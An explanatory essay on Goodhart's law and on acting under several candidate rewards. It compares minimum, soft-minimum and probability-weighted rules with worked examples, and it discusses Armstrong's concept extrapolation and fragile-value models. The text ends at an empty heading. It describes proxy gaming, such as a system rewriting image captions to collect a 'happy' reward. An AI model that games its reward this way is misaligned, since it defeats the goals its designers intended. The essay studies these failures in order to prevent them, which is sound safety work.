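# Does maximising a soft minimum of plausible rewards avoid Goodhart's law?

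## Goodhart's law, candidate rewards and the soft minimum

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking the thing it measures once someone turns it into a target. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In AI safety, the law refers to a more specific worry. An action's true utility is how good it is by the standard the system's designers have in mind. The system cannot observe true utility directly, so it maximises a proxy, a measurable or programmable stand-in. The harder it searches for high proxy scores, the more likely it is to find actions for which the proxy and true utility diverge.

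One response to Goodhart's law is to use several candidate rewards instead of a single proxy. A reward learned in familiar situations can usually be extended to unfamiliar ones in several plausible ways, and each extension is a candidate for the true utility. The system could choose the action whose worst score among the candidates is highest, or follow a softened version of that rule. The main alternative is to choose the action with the highest average score, weighting each candidate by its probability. Whether either rule avoids Goodhart's law depends a good deal on the kind of failure.

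### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy collapse. It distinguishes four variants, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart arises because a proxy is the true utility plus some error, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for a high error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a team that drafts basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest recruit is probably not the best player. Suppose that true utility and error both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and the same spread. An option with a proxy score of 10 then has an expected true utility of only 5, but an option with a score of 12 has an expected true utility of 6 and is still the better choice.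 *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the classification, argues that the regressional variant is not Goodhart at all. This argument has some merit, because in the simple normal model the relationship weakens at the top but does not collapse.

That mildness depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same model, in which the proxy equals the goal plus a discrepancy, and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the discrepancies are normally distributed. If large discrepancies are much more common, following a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation between proxy and goal turns negative among the highest proxy values, so past some point a better score means a worse outcome on average.

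In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system outside the range in which the proxy was found to work. For example, wind speed rises with height according to one relationship near the ground and another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a model that is right at low altitude can be wrong higher up. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this change of regime from a model that was too simple from the start. A low-degree polynomial may fit the observed data well because the higher-order terms are small there, but a search for extreme values leads to the region where those terms are large.

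Causal Goodhart happens when an intervention on the proxy breaks its connection with the goal. For example, a teacher who alters students' grades raises the measure without improving their learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a machine-learning example involving a reward model, a network trained to score outputs as humans would. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to use length as a feature, and selecting answers by their scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

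Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. In the standard example, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and local people bred cobras to collect it.

Keeping several candidate rewards mainly addresses the extremal variant. A single wind model that fits every low-altitude measurement gives no sign of when it becomes unreliable at higher altitudes. If two models agreed near the ground but disagreed higher up, the disagreement would at least be a warning that a cautious user could act on. This works only if the candidates disagree in the new region, and it is not obvious where a system would get such candidates.

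### How one learned reward becomes several

Stuart Armstrong, who moved from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to the company Aligned AI, has done much of the work on this question. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when the features or concepts behind a goal or reward break down. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend a concept to situations where it has broken down. Sometimes there is only one sensible way to do this. A car in a new colour is still a car, and although relativity changed the concept of energy, physicists had little doubt about which new concept replaced the old one. Other concepts can be extended in several sensible ways.

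His main example uses photographs of faces. In the training data, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every unsmiling face has the word "SAD". A system can classify all of these images correctly by reading either the expression or the caption. These two ways of extending the training labels disagree about an unsmiling face with "HAPPY" written on it, and the labelled data can't show which is right. The designers can't assume by default that expression is the right feature, because, as *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation* points out, they might have been building a text reader.

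For a classifier, this results in a wrong label. Armstrong's version in the interview is more serious because the system is rewarded for "happy" images and can change the captions. The system's own actions then make the captions stop matching the expressions, and rewriting the text is presumably much easier than making anyone smile. If the system acts only on the candidate reward based on captions, it collects its reward by captioning unhappy faces as happy.

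Aligned AI turned the example into a test called HappyFaces. An algorithm gets labelled images in which caption and expression always agree, together with unlabelled images that include some conflicting ones. It has to produce two classifiers, one for the caption and one for the expression, and a human can then say which was intended. Mostly random behaviour can score 0.75. When the company released the test, the best method reached 0.925 with conflicts in only 10 per cent of the unlabelled images. This is evidence that a system can generate rival candidates from data in a very simple setting where people had decided beforehand that two features mattered.

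Armstrong concedes that last point and illustrates it with images of two handwritten digits, one above the other, always zero over zero or one over one. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but for a learning algorithm there are hundreds, because the upper left curve of a single zero is enough to classify the image. Which of these features become separate candidates depends on which ones disagree in later data. If many later images show a zero over a one, the top and bottom digits become separate candidates. If they show digits whose left and right halves disagree, different features do.

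The number of extensions that fit the training data is practically unlimited, so a lot depends on which ones count as "plausible". Daniel Filan, the interviewer, tests this with a deliberately silly case. Suppose someone has always wanted a high bank balance. One extension of that preference is that they will go on wanting it. Another is that they will want it only until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and then want the reverse. Both fit the past perfectly. Armstrong replies that the second should count for very little because it is more complex, the rest of human values show no such reversals, and people would reject it if asked. That seems right about bank balances, but it leaves open how a program would make the same judgement about less silly cases. Armstrong suggests trading off several criteria, such as simplicity and agreement with what people say about their values,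 which is a sketch of an answer.

He also thinks that choosing among the candidates is the smaller part of the job. If a system is undecided between videos of happy people and actual happy people, most of the problem is already solved, because the right answer is among the candidates. The assumption that the true utility is among them is called realizability, and what the rules below can guarantee depends heavily on it.

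### Three rules for acting on the candidates

Here uᵢ is the score that candidate i gives an action, and pᵢ is the probability that candidate i is the true utility. The probabilities sum to 1.

The minimum rule chooses the action with the highest value of min uᵢ. It ignores the candidates' probabilities, except that it excludes any candidate with probability zero. Given realizability, an action's true utility is at least as high as its lowest score.

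The Bayesian mixture is the average Σ pᵢuᵢ, and a system that follows it picks the action with the highest average. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski attributes the idea to Armstrong and describes it as representing uncertainty about the objective instead of trying to get one objective as correct as possible.

The soft minimum sits between the two:

−T log( Σ pᵢ exp(−uᵢ/T) )

The logarithm is natural, and T is a positive number called the temperature. The formula first turns each score u into exp(−u/T), which is enormous for very bad scores and close to zero for very good ones. It then averages these numbers, weighted by the probabilities. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −T converts the average back to the scale of utility.

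A small example shows how the rules differ. It has three equally likely candidate rewards and three possible actions. Action A scores (12, 3, −6), so it is superb under the first candidate but harmful under the third. Action B scores (3, 2, 2). The default action N, which might be doing nothing, scores (0, 0, 0).

A ranks first under the average, with 3 against 2.33 for B, but B ranks first under the minimum, with 2 against −6 for A. For the soft minimum at T = 1, A's three scores become exp(−12) (about 0.000006), exp(−3) (about 0.05) and exp(6) (about 403.4). Their average is about 134.5, whose logarithm is 4.90, so the soft minimum of A is −4.90. The same steps give about 2.24 for B, so B ranks first under the soft minimum too.

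| Rule | A | B | N | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −6 | 2 | 0 | B |
| Soft minimum, T = 0.1 | −5.89 | 2.04 | 0 | B |
| Soft minimum, T = 1 | −4.90 | 2.24 | 0 | B |
| Soft minimum, T = 10 | 0.46 | 2.32 | 0 | B |
| Soft minimum, T = 100 | 2.73 | 2.33 | 0 | A |
| Average | 3 | 2.33 | 0 | A |

At T = 1, the third candidate supplies more than 99.9 per cent of the sum for A. If the first candidate's score rose from 12 to 1,000, the soft minimum of A would change by less than a ten-millionth, while the average would rise from 3 to about 332. At a low temperature, a high score from one candidate barely raises the soft minimum if another candidate gives the action a low score.

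The table suggests that the soft minimum moves from the minimum to the average as T grows, and a little algebra confirms it. Let m be the lowest score. The soft minimum equals

m − T log( Σ pᵢ exp(−(uᵢ − m)/T) )

The sum inside this logarithm is at least q, the probability of the lowest-scoring candidate, and at most 1. The soft minimum therefore exceeds m by at most T log(1/q), and this gap shrinks to zero as T approaches zero. For A at T = 1, the gap is almost exactly log 3, or 1.10, so the soft minimum is −4.90 rather than −6.

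For very large T, exp(−u/T) is close to 1 − u/T. The weighted sum is then close to 1 minus the average score divided by T, and the logarithm and the factor −T turn this back into the average. If we include the next term in the expansion, the soft minimum is roughly the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the candidates, equal to the variance of the scores divided by 2T. The variance of A's scores is 54, so the penalty at T = 100 is 0.27, which accounts for the 2.73 in the table.

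At any temperature, the soft minimum lies between the minimum score m and the average score. No term exp(−uᵢ/T) is larger than exp(−m/T), so their weighted average is not either, and the soft minimum cannot fall below m. Because the exponential function is convex, the average of several exponentials is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality). The minus sign in front of the formula reverses this inequality, so the soft minimum cannot exceed the average score. When all the candidates give an action the same score, the minimum, the soft minimum and the average are equal.

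These numbers assume that all three candidates give N a score of zero, and that one point on the first candidate's scale counts for as much as one point on the third's. Choosing the zero and the unit is called normalisation, and the training data doesn't determine it. The temperature T depends on this choice because it has the same units as the scores. If every score is multiplied by ten, T must also be multiplied by ten to get the same ranking. The user has to choose T by deciding how much caution is right, because the formula doesn't set it.

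### Two places for a minimum

People discussing the soft minimum often confuse two proposals that look similar. One takes a minimum over the different things valued within a single utility function. The other takes it over rival utility functions, only one of which can be true.

The first kind appears in a comment under *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, which suggests that the best utility function looks like a "smoothmin" of some subset of features. This is a claim about what is good. For example, a world with plenty of art but no food is bad, and more art does not fix it. Armstrong discusses the second kind in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, where he contrasts a minimum over different utility functions with a Bayesian mix of them. This minimum concerns how to act when one does not know what is good.

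The two are easy to confuse because they can produce the same number. For example, an outcome might have 10 units of liberty and 1 unit of the absence of pain. Someone who is certain that utility equals the smaller of the two amounts gives this outcome a 1. Someone who is unsure whether only liberty matters or only the absence of pain does, and who applies the minimum rule to these two candidates, also gives it a 1.

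A minimum inside the utility function and a minimum over candidate rewards can value the same gamble differently. Suppose a coin toss decides between 10 units of liberty with no relief from pain, and 10 units of relief with no liberty. With the minimum inside the utility function, both outcomes are worth 0, and so is the gamble. With the minimum over candidates, the liberty candidate and the pain candidate each give the gamble an expected score of 5, so it is worth 5. The two minimums also respond differently to new information. If the system learns for certain that only liberty matters, the liberty candidate is the only one left, and the value of an outcome with 10 units of liberty and 1 of relief rises from 1 to 10. With the minimum inside the utility function, that outcome is still worth 1, because this minimum doesn't represent uncertainty about what matters.

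Armstrong does not consistently separate the two cases in the interview. When Filan asks whether one has to pick a single extrapolation, he answers that one can always be conservative across them, because people have diminishing returns, which lets them combine preferences that would otherwise clash. He says that there may be no definite answer to how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth, but that most answers people would give lead neither to a world without art nor to a world without people. This is a sensible point about goods, but it does not by itself show how to treat two theories when one is simply mistaken. Later he proposes adding up logarithms to combine "the different values or preferences or possible preferences", a phrase that covers both cases. He also calls conservative combination "more a placeholder than a full method".

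The distinction between a minimum over goods and a minimum over candidates matters because evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. A supporter of the Bayesian mixture can accept everything about diminishing returns, write a soft minimum over goods into every candidate, and still average the candidates. An argument against averaging must therefore give a reason for caution about the candidates themselves. The scores of A, B and N are totals, so any minimum over goods within a candidate has already been applied in calculating the 12, the 3 and the −6.

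## The case for maximising a minimum or soft minimum

An action that scores 1,000, 0 and −998 under three equally likely candidate utilities averages 0.67, so the Bayesian mixture ranks it above doing nothing, even though it would be disastrous if the third candidate were the true utility. Supporters of the minimum and the soft minimum want a limit on such losses that holds however hard the system searches.

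### A floor under the outcome

The minimum rule provides such a limit if the true utility is one of the candidates and there is a default action that every candidate scores at 0. The rule chooses the action with the highest lowest score. Since the default's lowest score is 0, the chosen action scores at least 0 under every candidate, including the true utility.

This argument doesn't use the candidates' probabilities or the number of available actions. The floor is the same whether a system compares ten actions or a trillion, which makes the argument attractive as an answer to Goodhart's law.

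The guarantee holds even if the true utility is not a candidate, as long as at least one candidate does not overrate the chosen action. This can be a different candidate for each action. If the most accurate candidate overrates the action by 0.5, the floor drops to −0.5. The guarantee fails only when every candidate badly overrates the same action, but a strong optimiser might find such actions.

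Armstrong prefers averaging, but he grants in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that a rule based on a minimum can plausibly bound the downside risk in some circumstances.

The soft minimum has a lower floor. The default scores 0 everywhere, so its soft minimum is 0, and the chosen action's soft minimum must be at least that. From the formula, this means

Σ pᵢ exp(−uᵢ/T) ≤ 1

Every term in the sum is positive, so the term for the true utility cannot exceed 1 by itself. If the true candidate has probability p and gives the action a score of u, then p exp(−u/T) ≤ 1, and rearranging gives

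u ≥ −T log(1/p)

With p = 1/3 and T = 1, the floor is −log 3, or about −1.1. An action with scores of (100, 100, −1.09) comes very close to this floor, but its soft minimum is about 0.01, so the rule would rank it above doing nothing. The floor is −11 at T = 10 and −110 at T = 100. Both floors give little protection if scores normally run from −6 to 12.

The floor also depends on p, but only through its logarithm, so a true candidate to which the designers gave a probability of one in a thousand still has a floor of −6.9 at T = 1. The same inequality limits the total probability of the candidates under which the chosen action scores −L or lower. Each contributes at least its probability times exp(L/T), so their combined probability is at most exp(−L/T). At T = 1, the candidates under which the action scores −5 or lower have a combined probability of at most 0.7 per cent.

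Repeated use weakens the soft minimum's guarantee. A system that applies the soft minimum separately to ten decisions could lose 1.1 on each, or 11 in total. If it applies the rule once to the whole plan, and doing nothing throughout is worth 0, it can lose at most 1.1 in total. The minimum rule guarantees at least 0 in both cases.

Under a strict minimum, a low score from any one candidate can rule out an action. Suppose the only alternative to doing nothing has scores of (50, 50, −0.5). The strict rule chooses to do nothing, but at T = 1 the action has a soft minimum of 0.60, so the soft rule accepts it. *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) argues for this kind of compromise and warns that a strict minimum over dozens of objectives might be too inflexible. It also favours a gradual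 trade-off over a threshold below which an objective has priority and above which it counts for nothing, partly because designers may not know in advance where to put the threshold.

One of their rules turns each score x into 1 − exp(−cx) and adds up the results. This ranks actions exactly as the soft minimum does with equal probabilities and T = 1/c, because both depend only on the sum of the exponentials. Doing nothing scores 0, which the paper makes a design principle so that an agent can tell whether acting is better than not acting. A drawback is that no objective can contribute more than 1, so Smith and colleagues propose a second rule that scores gains with a logarithm, ln(cx + 1) when x is positive. With c = 1, a gain of about 4.6 on one objective makes up for a loss of 1 on another under this rule. They tested the second rule in small gridworlds. Their objectives may stand for moral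 systems, values or different people's preferences, so their argument covers more than rival guesses about one true utility.

Another way to limit vetoes is to ignore the least likely candidates. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) does this with models of the world instead of rewards. Its agent keeps the most likely models until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95 per cent, then maximises expected reward under the worst of them. The agent gets the full protection of a minimum, but only if the true model is among those it keeps. The soft minimum has no cut-off, but it protects every candidate a little less.

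### The soft minimum as a game

Besides being smooth, the soft minimum has a natural interpretation as a game against an imaginary adversary. The designers start with probabilities p for the candidate rewards. After the system proposes an action, the adversary replaces p with new weights q, also adding up to 1, to make the action look as bad as possible. Changing the weights incurs a penalty for the adversary, which is added to the system's score.

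The price is T times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(q‖p) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The divergence is 0 if the adversary leaves the weights alone and positive otherwise. Putting all the weight on candidate i costs log(1/pᵢ), so it is expensive to bet everything on an unlikely candidate. The adversary picks q to minimise

Σ qᵢuᵢ + T D(q‖p)

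The smallest value it can reach is exactly the soft minimum. To see this, let Z be the sum Σ pᵢ exp(−uᵢ/T), and let rᵢ be candidate i's share of that sum, pᵢ exp(−uᵢ/T)/Z. Substituting these into the adversary's total turns it into

T D(q‖r) − T log Z

The second part is the soft minimum and does not depend on q. The first part is never negative and is 0 when q = r. The adversary therefore does best by choosing r, which multiplies each candidate's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially as its score falls.

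Action A from the earlier example has scores of (12, 3, −6). At T = 1, the adversary moves almost all the weight to the third candidate, which lowers the weighted score to −6.00. Adding the penalty of 1.10 for this shift gives the soft minimum of −4.90. At T = 10, the penalty for such a large shift is too high, so the adversary chooses weights of about 0.11, 0.26 and 0.64. These give a weighted score of −1.78 and a penalty of 2.24, for a soft minimum of 0.46. This explains the two limits of the soft minimum, because the penalty for moving the weights is almost zero when T is near zero and prohibitively large when T is very large.

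The guarantee also follows from the game, because the adversary can always put all the weight on the true candidate and incur a penalty of T log(1/p). The soft minimum therefore exceeds the action's true utility by at most T log(1/p).

In the game, the rule also offers some protection against wrong probabilities. Suppose the designers give three candidates equal probabilities, but the evidence supports 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The divergence between these sets of weights is about 0.15. At T = 1, any action that the soft minimum ranks above the default has an expected score of at least −0.15 under the better weights. The Bayesian mixture offers no similar protection. The action with scores of (1,000, 0, −998) averages 0.67 under the designers' weights but −399 under the better ones. I think this is one of the more persuasive points in favour of the soft minimum, because designers are unlikely to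 get the probabilities exactly right.

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, prove a closely related result. Their agent maximises expected utility minus a penalty for moving away from a prior policy. This is equivalent to a game against an imaginary adversary, who can reduce the utility of the agent's options but incurs an exponential penalty for doing so. When the adversary plays its best strategy, the agent is indifferent among its options. The agent's penalty is a divergence between two policies, whereas the divergence in the soft minimum is between two sets of probabilities for the candidates.

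Maximising a minimum means planning as if an opponent had chosen the true utility to spite the system, and it is fair to ask why the system should do this when no such opponent exists. A comment under *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* describes a case with a real opponent. A vehicle has to cross a minefield, and every route passes over some places where there might be mines. If the driver can predict where the opponent put the mines, or at least assign probabilities, ordinary expected utility is enough. If the driver knows only that the opponent wants to blow up the vehicle, the sensible approach is to look for the worst distribution of mines and choose a route, perhaps at random, with that in mind. The commenter suggests that this is much closer to maximising a minimum than to using a Bayesian mixture.

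The errors in candidate rewards are in place before the system starts looking for an action, so no opponent chooses them in response to the system. But searching for the best action can partly have the same effect. A system that compares a million actions and takes the one with the highest score tends to pick the action with the largest error in its favour. The size of that error depends on how the system combines the candidate rewards.

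### Why independent errors are hard to exploit

Suppose that all actions are actually equally good, so that any difference in their scores is error, and that the errors of each candidate reward are independent of the others'. In a search through a million actions, on average one will have an error above the level that any given action has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding. That level is a reasonable measure of how badly the search can mislead the system.

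If candidates' errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a single candidate's error has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 4.75. Averaging five candidates divides the standard deviation by the square root of 5, which lowers that level to 2.13. The minimum exceeds a level only if all five errors do, and the probability of this is the fifth power of the probability for one candidate. A one-in-a-million result therefore requires each error to have about a 6.3 per cent chance of exceeding the level, which corresponds to a level of 1.53.

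Large errors may be far more common than under a normal distribution. Under a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the probability that an error exceeds x is 1/x² for any x above 1, so one candidate's error exceeds 1,000 about once in a million actions. When the average of five errors is very large, it is usually because one of them is very large, and the probability that their sum exceeds s is roughly 5/s². This probability is one in a million when the sum is about 2,240, which is an average of about 450. The minimum exceeds x only if all five errors do, which has probability (1/x²)⁵, or 1/x¹⁰. This is one in a million when x is about 4.

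| Score the system maximises | Normal errors | Pareto errors |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 4.75 | 1,000 |
| Average of five | 2.13 | about 450 |
| Minimum of five | 1.53 | about 4 |

The normal column makes the minimum look better than it is. The lowest of five standard normal errors averages −1.16, so taking the minimum lowers every action's score, which doesn't help to choose among them. Relative to a typical action, the one-in-a-million error is about 2.7 for the minimum and 2.13 for the average, so with normal errors the average is the better guide to which action is best. The lower scores help only when the system compares the actions with a default whose value it knows exactly, because they make an error less likely to lead it to abandon the default.

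*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes an objection to informal stories about Goodhart's law, and the objection starts from a normal model of this kind. The minimum matters more for the dangerous, thick-tailed errors, where its advantage is very large.

Suppose that one extra action is truly 100 points better than the million others. With Pareto errors, about a hundred of the inferior actions score higher than the good one under a single candidate, and about twenty do under the average of five. Under the minimum of five, the chance that even one does is negligible, because all five candidates would have to overrate the same action by more than 100 points.

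The minimum's error also grows much more slowly as optimisation pressure increases. If the system compares a trillion actions instead of a million, the error rises from 1,000 to a million for one candidate and from about 450 to about 450,000 for the average, but only from 4 to 16 for the minimum. The soft minimum keeps most of this benefit. With five equally likely candidates and T = 1, it is never more than log 5, or 1.6, above the minimum, so its one-in-a-million error is at most 5.6.

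Smith and colleagues make a similar argument without the arithmetic. They suggest that having several objectives, none of which can dominate, helps against Goodhart's law because no single measure comes under too much pressure. They add that the measures should be "somewhat uncorrelated", and the calculation depends on that condition. If all five candidates overrate an action by 1,000 for the same reason, the minimum also overrates it by 1,000.

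### Armstrong's models of fragile value

Armstrong's models of fragile value take the minimum within a single utility function rather than across rival ones, but they still show how a minimum changes an optimiser's behaviour.

*On the fragility of values* gives the simpler and earlier model. Its utility function U equals the lowest of a hundred valuable components, such as friendship, love and autonomy. The programmers forget autonomy and write down a function V that equals the lowest of the other 99. A system that maximises V has no reason to raise autonomy above zero, so U will probably be about zero, however high the other 99 components are.

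Other mistakes are much less serious. Suppose the programmers include all hundred components but accidentally add a term W, which is always between 0 and 1. A system that maximises U + W ends up at most one unit of U below the best possible outcome, because no gain in W could offset a larger loss. Armstrong concludes that values are fragile while people are defining them but fairly robust once the definition is complete.

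One commenter doubted that a forgotten component would be zero, since a system can produce plenty of something without trying to, as the modern economy does with carbon dioxide. Armstrong replied that most things nobody is maximising will not turn up as by-products. Another commenter questioned the strict minimum by imagining an AI that could multiply nearly every component by a thousand, but only by reducing one of them by 0.001 per cent. Maximising a strict minimum would rule this out if the reduced component was already the lowest. A soft minimum handles the case better. If all hundred components start at 1 and have equal weight, the change raises the soft minimum at T = 1 from 1 to about 5.6.

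In the later model, from *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, a system has a budget of 1,000 to invest in 1,005 variables, which all start at 0 and cannot go below it. The system knows that people care about five particular variables and exactly 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. Investments have diminishing returns. Investing 200 in a variable raises it to about 14, which fits a rule where investing x raises it to √x.

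Armstrong first has the system maximise the mean of the five known variables. It invests 200 in each, raises them all to about 14.1, and leaves the other 1,000 at zero. This is a standard Goodhart failure because people care about 100 of the variables it ignores.

Next, the system maximises the expected mean of all 105 variables that people care about. Each unknown variable has only a one-in-ten chance of mattering, so it gets some investment, but less than a known one. With no further complications, the square-root rule gives 8.2 for each known variable and 0.82 for each unknown one. The true mean of the 105 variables rises from 0.67 under the first objective to 1.17.

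Armstrong then makes between 1 and 99 of the unknown variables "stiff", meaning much harder to raise. He writes that a stiff variable needs 40 times more investment to reach the same value, but the behaviour he reports fits a harsher rule. Under that rule, an investment of x raises a stiff variable to only √x/40, so reaching the same value takes 1,600 times the investment. A system maximising the expected mean invests almost nothing in the stiff variables under either rule. Armstrong reports an expected utility of about 0.13, falling to 0.12 as the number of stiff variables grows. The formulas here give 1.17 and 1.13, so some detail of the original calculation must be different, but the decline is slight in both versions.

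He considers this result better but still unsatisfactory, because human value is fragile and some of the neglected variables probably matter. In the third version, utility is the minimum of the 105 variables that people care about, and the system maximises its expected value. With 40 stiff variables, the harsher rule gives these results:

| What the system maximises | Each known variable | Each ordinary unknown variable | Each stiff variable |
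|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five known variables | 14.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected mean of the 105 | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.0005 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

With only a few stiff variables, the third system gambles that people care about none of them. If there are ten, the chance of this is about 35 per cent, and the system raises the ordinary variables to 0.91 but the stiff ones to only 0.11. The gamble becomes less attractive as the number of stiff variables grows, and from about 39 onwards the system keeps all 1,005 variables at the same level. This agrees with Armstrong's report that by 40 the system has to treat its utility as the minimum of all the variables. Under the milder rule, the system would keep all the variables level whenever there was at least one stiff variable.

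Armstrong says that this behaviour "does not feel Goodharty at all". But with 40 stiff variables, the system spends more than 98 per cent of its budget on them, though only about four are likely to matter. The mean of the variables that people care about is 0.12, compared with 1.15 under the second objective. Whether this is wise depends on whether a world is only as good as its worst feature. Armstrong says that a soft minimum would also work and would allow less conservative trade-offs.

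The model is a defence of expected utility. Its caution comes from a minimum inside the utility function, and the system still averages over its uncertainty about which variables matter. The minimum rule would treat each possible list of 100 variables as a separate candidate and optimise for the worst one. With ten stiff variables, it would raise every variable to 0.24, which guarantees a true minimum of 0.24. Armstrong's system accepts a 65 per cent chance of a true minimum of 0.11 and a 35 per cent chance of 0.91, because the expected value is higher, at 0.38. With enough stiff variables, his system no longer takes this gamble, and the two approaches choose the same investments.

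The model also provides little evidence about the worst-case guarantee, because no variable can fall below its starting value of 0. The system can waste its budget or neglect something important, but no investment can leave people worse off than doing nothing. Armstrong notes that the system starts with a complete list of the variables people might care about, and that it is never uncertain whether people want a variable to be high or low. When a reader asked how the model deals with adversarial agents, he answered that it doesn't really. Another commenter objected that it leaves out cases in which optimisation changes how the known variables relate to what people want. Armstrong replied that a system that expects such changes, and includes them in its utility, would become more conservative.

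He advises checking that the utility function includes everything known about the uncertainty before giving up on expected utility. He argues similarly in *All I know is Goodhart* that even knowing only that maximising a proxy tends to be harmful should change what a system does.

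## The case for a probability-weighted average instead

Armstrong's main objection to the minimum is that any good argument for using one "becomes a tool to improve our Bayesian mix". In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, he imagines someone who wants a minimum, or a smooth minimum, to avoid a problem they have found with the mixture. To make their case, they have to say what the problem is. Designers can then ask how bad it is and how much they would give up to avoid it, and add a matching penalty to the candidate rewards.

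The mixture can weigh a danger against what the system would gain by accepting it. Action A from the earlier example scores (12, 3, −6). Suppose the designers worry that the loss under the third candidate would be irreversible. Under the minimum rule, the system picks B however high A scores under the first candidate. Under the mixture, the designers could lower the −6 to −9 to account for the irreversibility. A's average then falls from 3 to 2, and the system picks B, which averages 2.33. But if A scored 30 under the first candidate, its average would be 8 and the system would pick A despite the risk.

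Armstrong calls the argument "not fully proven". He admits he has been a bit unfair, because he built his mixture with some care but made the minimum by taking the lowest of the same functions. He expects a better minimum, designed with the likely trade-offs in mind, would look a lot like a mixture. He also grants that people may be too clever when they try to write down all their preferences, in which case the cruder minimum could be safer in practice.

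A general distrust of the probabilities is a reason for caution that is hard to express as a penalty. Suppose the designers give three candidates equal weight but suspect that one of them, they can't say which, deserves 0.6 and the others 0.2 each. Averaging over the three possibilities gives each candidate a weight of one third again, so the mixture ranks every action as before. Someone using the soft minimum could respond to the same doubt by lowering T. A supporter of averaging would probably answer that the designers have no reason to change anything if they don't know which candidate is underweighted. That answer is consistent, but it is less reassuring when a strong optimiser will act on those weights.

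### Valuable, necessary and disastrous variables

The 2021 post compares the mixture and the minimum in a model with three kinds of variable. Valuable variables add up, so that more of one makes up for less of another. Necessary variables, such as the existence of conscious minds, must stay above zero or the valuable ones count for nothing. Disaster variables, such as suffering, do enormous harm if they go far below zero. The utility of an outcome is

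(sum of the valuable variables) × (1 if every necessary variable is above zero, otherwise 0) − (sum of exp(−v) over the disaster variables v)

The system has a complete list of variables that might belong to each kind, but it doesn't know which of them do. If each kind has ten possible variables, two of which count, there are 45 possible pairs for each kind and 91,125 candidates in all. Armstrong's mixture gives all the candidates equal weight.

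| Kind of variable | Effect on the mixture | Effect on the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable | Each adds one fifth of its value | Only the two lowest count |
| Necessary | One at zero removes a fifth of the value from the valuable variables | One at zero removes all of it |
| Disaster | Each costs one fifth of exp(−v) | The two lowest cost exp(−v) each |

Suppose eight of the possibly valuable variables are at 10 and two are at 1. Leaving the disaster variables aside, the mixture gives this outcome 16.4 and the minimum gives it 2. If the system doubles the eight higher variables, the mixture rises to 32.4 and the minimum stays at 2. Armstrong thinks the mixture is right here, because by definition these variables trade off against one another. If low values of a variable are dangerous, the designers should put it in another category as well. Happiness, for example, might add value in ordinary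 conditions but lead to disaster if it falls below some critical level. A variable that has to stay within a range can go on the list twice, once for each end.

The two rules treat disaster variables more alike than they appear to. A variable at −5 has a penalty of 148 under the minimum and 30 under the mixture. Dividing an exponential penalty by five is the same as raising the variable by log 5, or about 1.6, so the mixture treats a variable at −5 as the minimum would treat one at about −3.4. The mixture therefore already penalises suffering very heavily, because the caution comes from the exponential shape of the penalty.

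The mixture and the minimum differ most when variables may be necessary. Armstrong gives an extreme case where only one of a trillion trillion possibly necessary variables is actually necessary. If any one of them falls to zero, the mixture loses a trillionth of a trillionth of the value from the valuable variables, while the minimum loses all of it.

After that loss, a system that maximises the minimum has almost no reason to preserve the remaining value. Suppose the valuable variables add up to 1,000,000, and the system can cut them to 1 in return for a one-in-a-billion chance of lifting the failed variable above zero. The minimum is now 0 because the failed variable is necessary under some candidate reward. The gamble raises the minimum to one billionth, so the system accepts. It would also accept if the valuable variables added up to a trillion, and Armstrong concludes that the value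 it would sacrifice is potentially unbounded.

The soft minimum handles this case only slightly better. The candidate that counts the failed variable has a probability of one in a trillion trillion, so at T = 1 the soft minimum before the gamble is about 55.3. A system that maximises it would not cut the valuable variables to 1, but it would cut them from 1,000,000 to 100 for the same tiny chance, because totals far above 55 barely affect the soft minimum. This seems the most damaging example for both rules, although it requires a candidate that almost nobody believes. A designer could drop such candidates, but deciding which ones are too unlikely to matter is already a step towards weighing probabilities.

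The mixture tolerates some mistakes. If the designers think that four of the ten possibly necessary variables count, when only two do, the system estimates the loss from sacrificing one at 40 per cent instead of 20. Leaving a necessary variable off the list is much worse, as happened with autonomy in Armstrong's earlier model. He accepts that Goodhart's law will always be a problem when key variables are missing. If the candidates mention only economic output and human survival, no way of combining them will add happiness to the system's goal.

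### When one candidate should get everything

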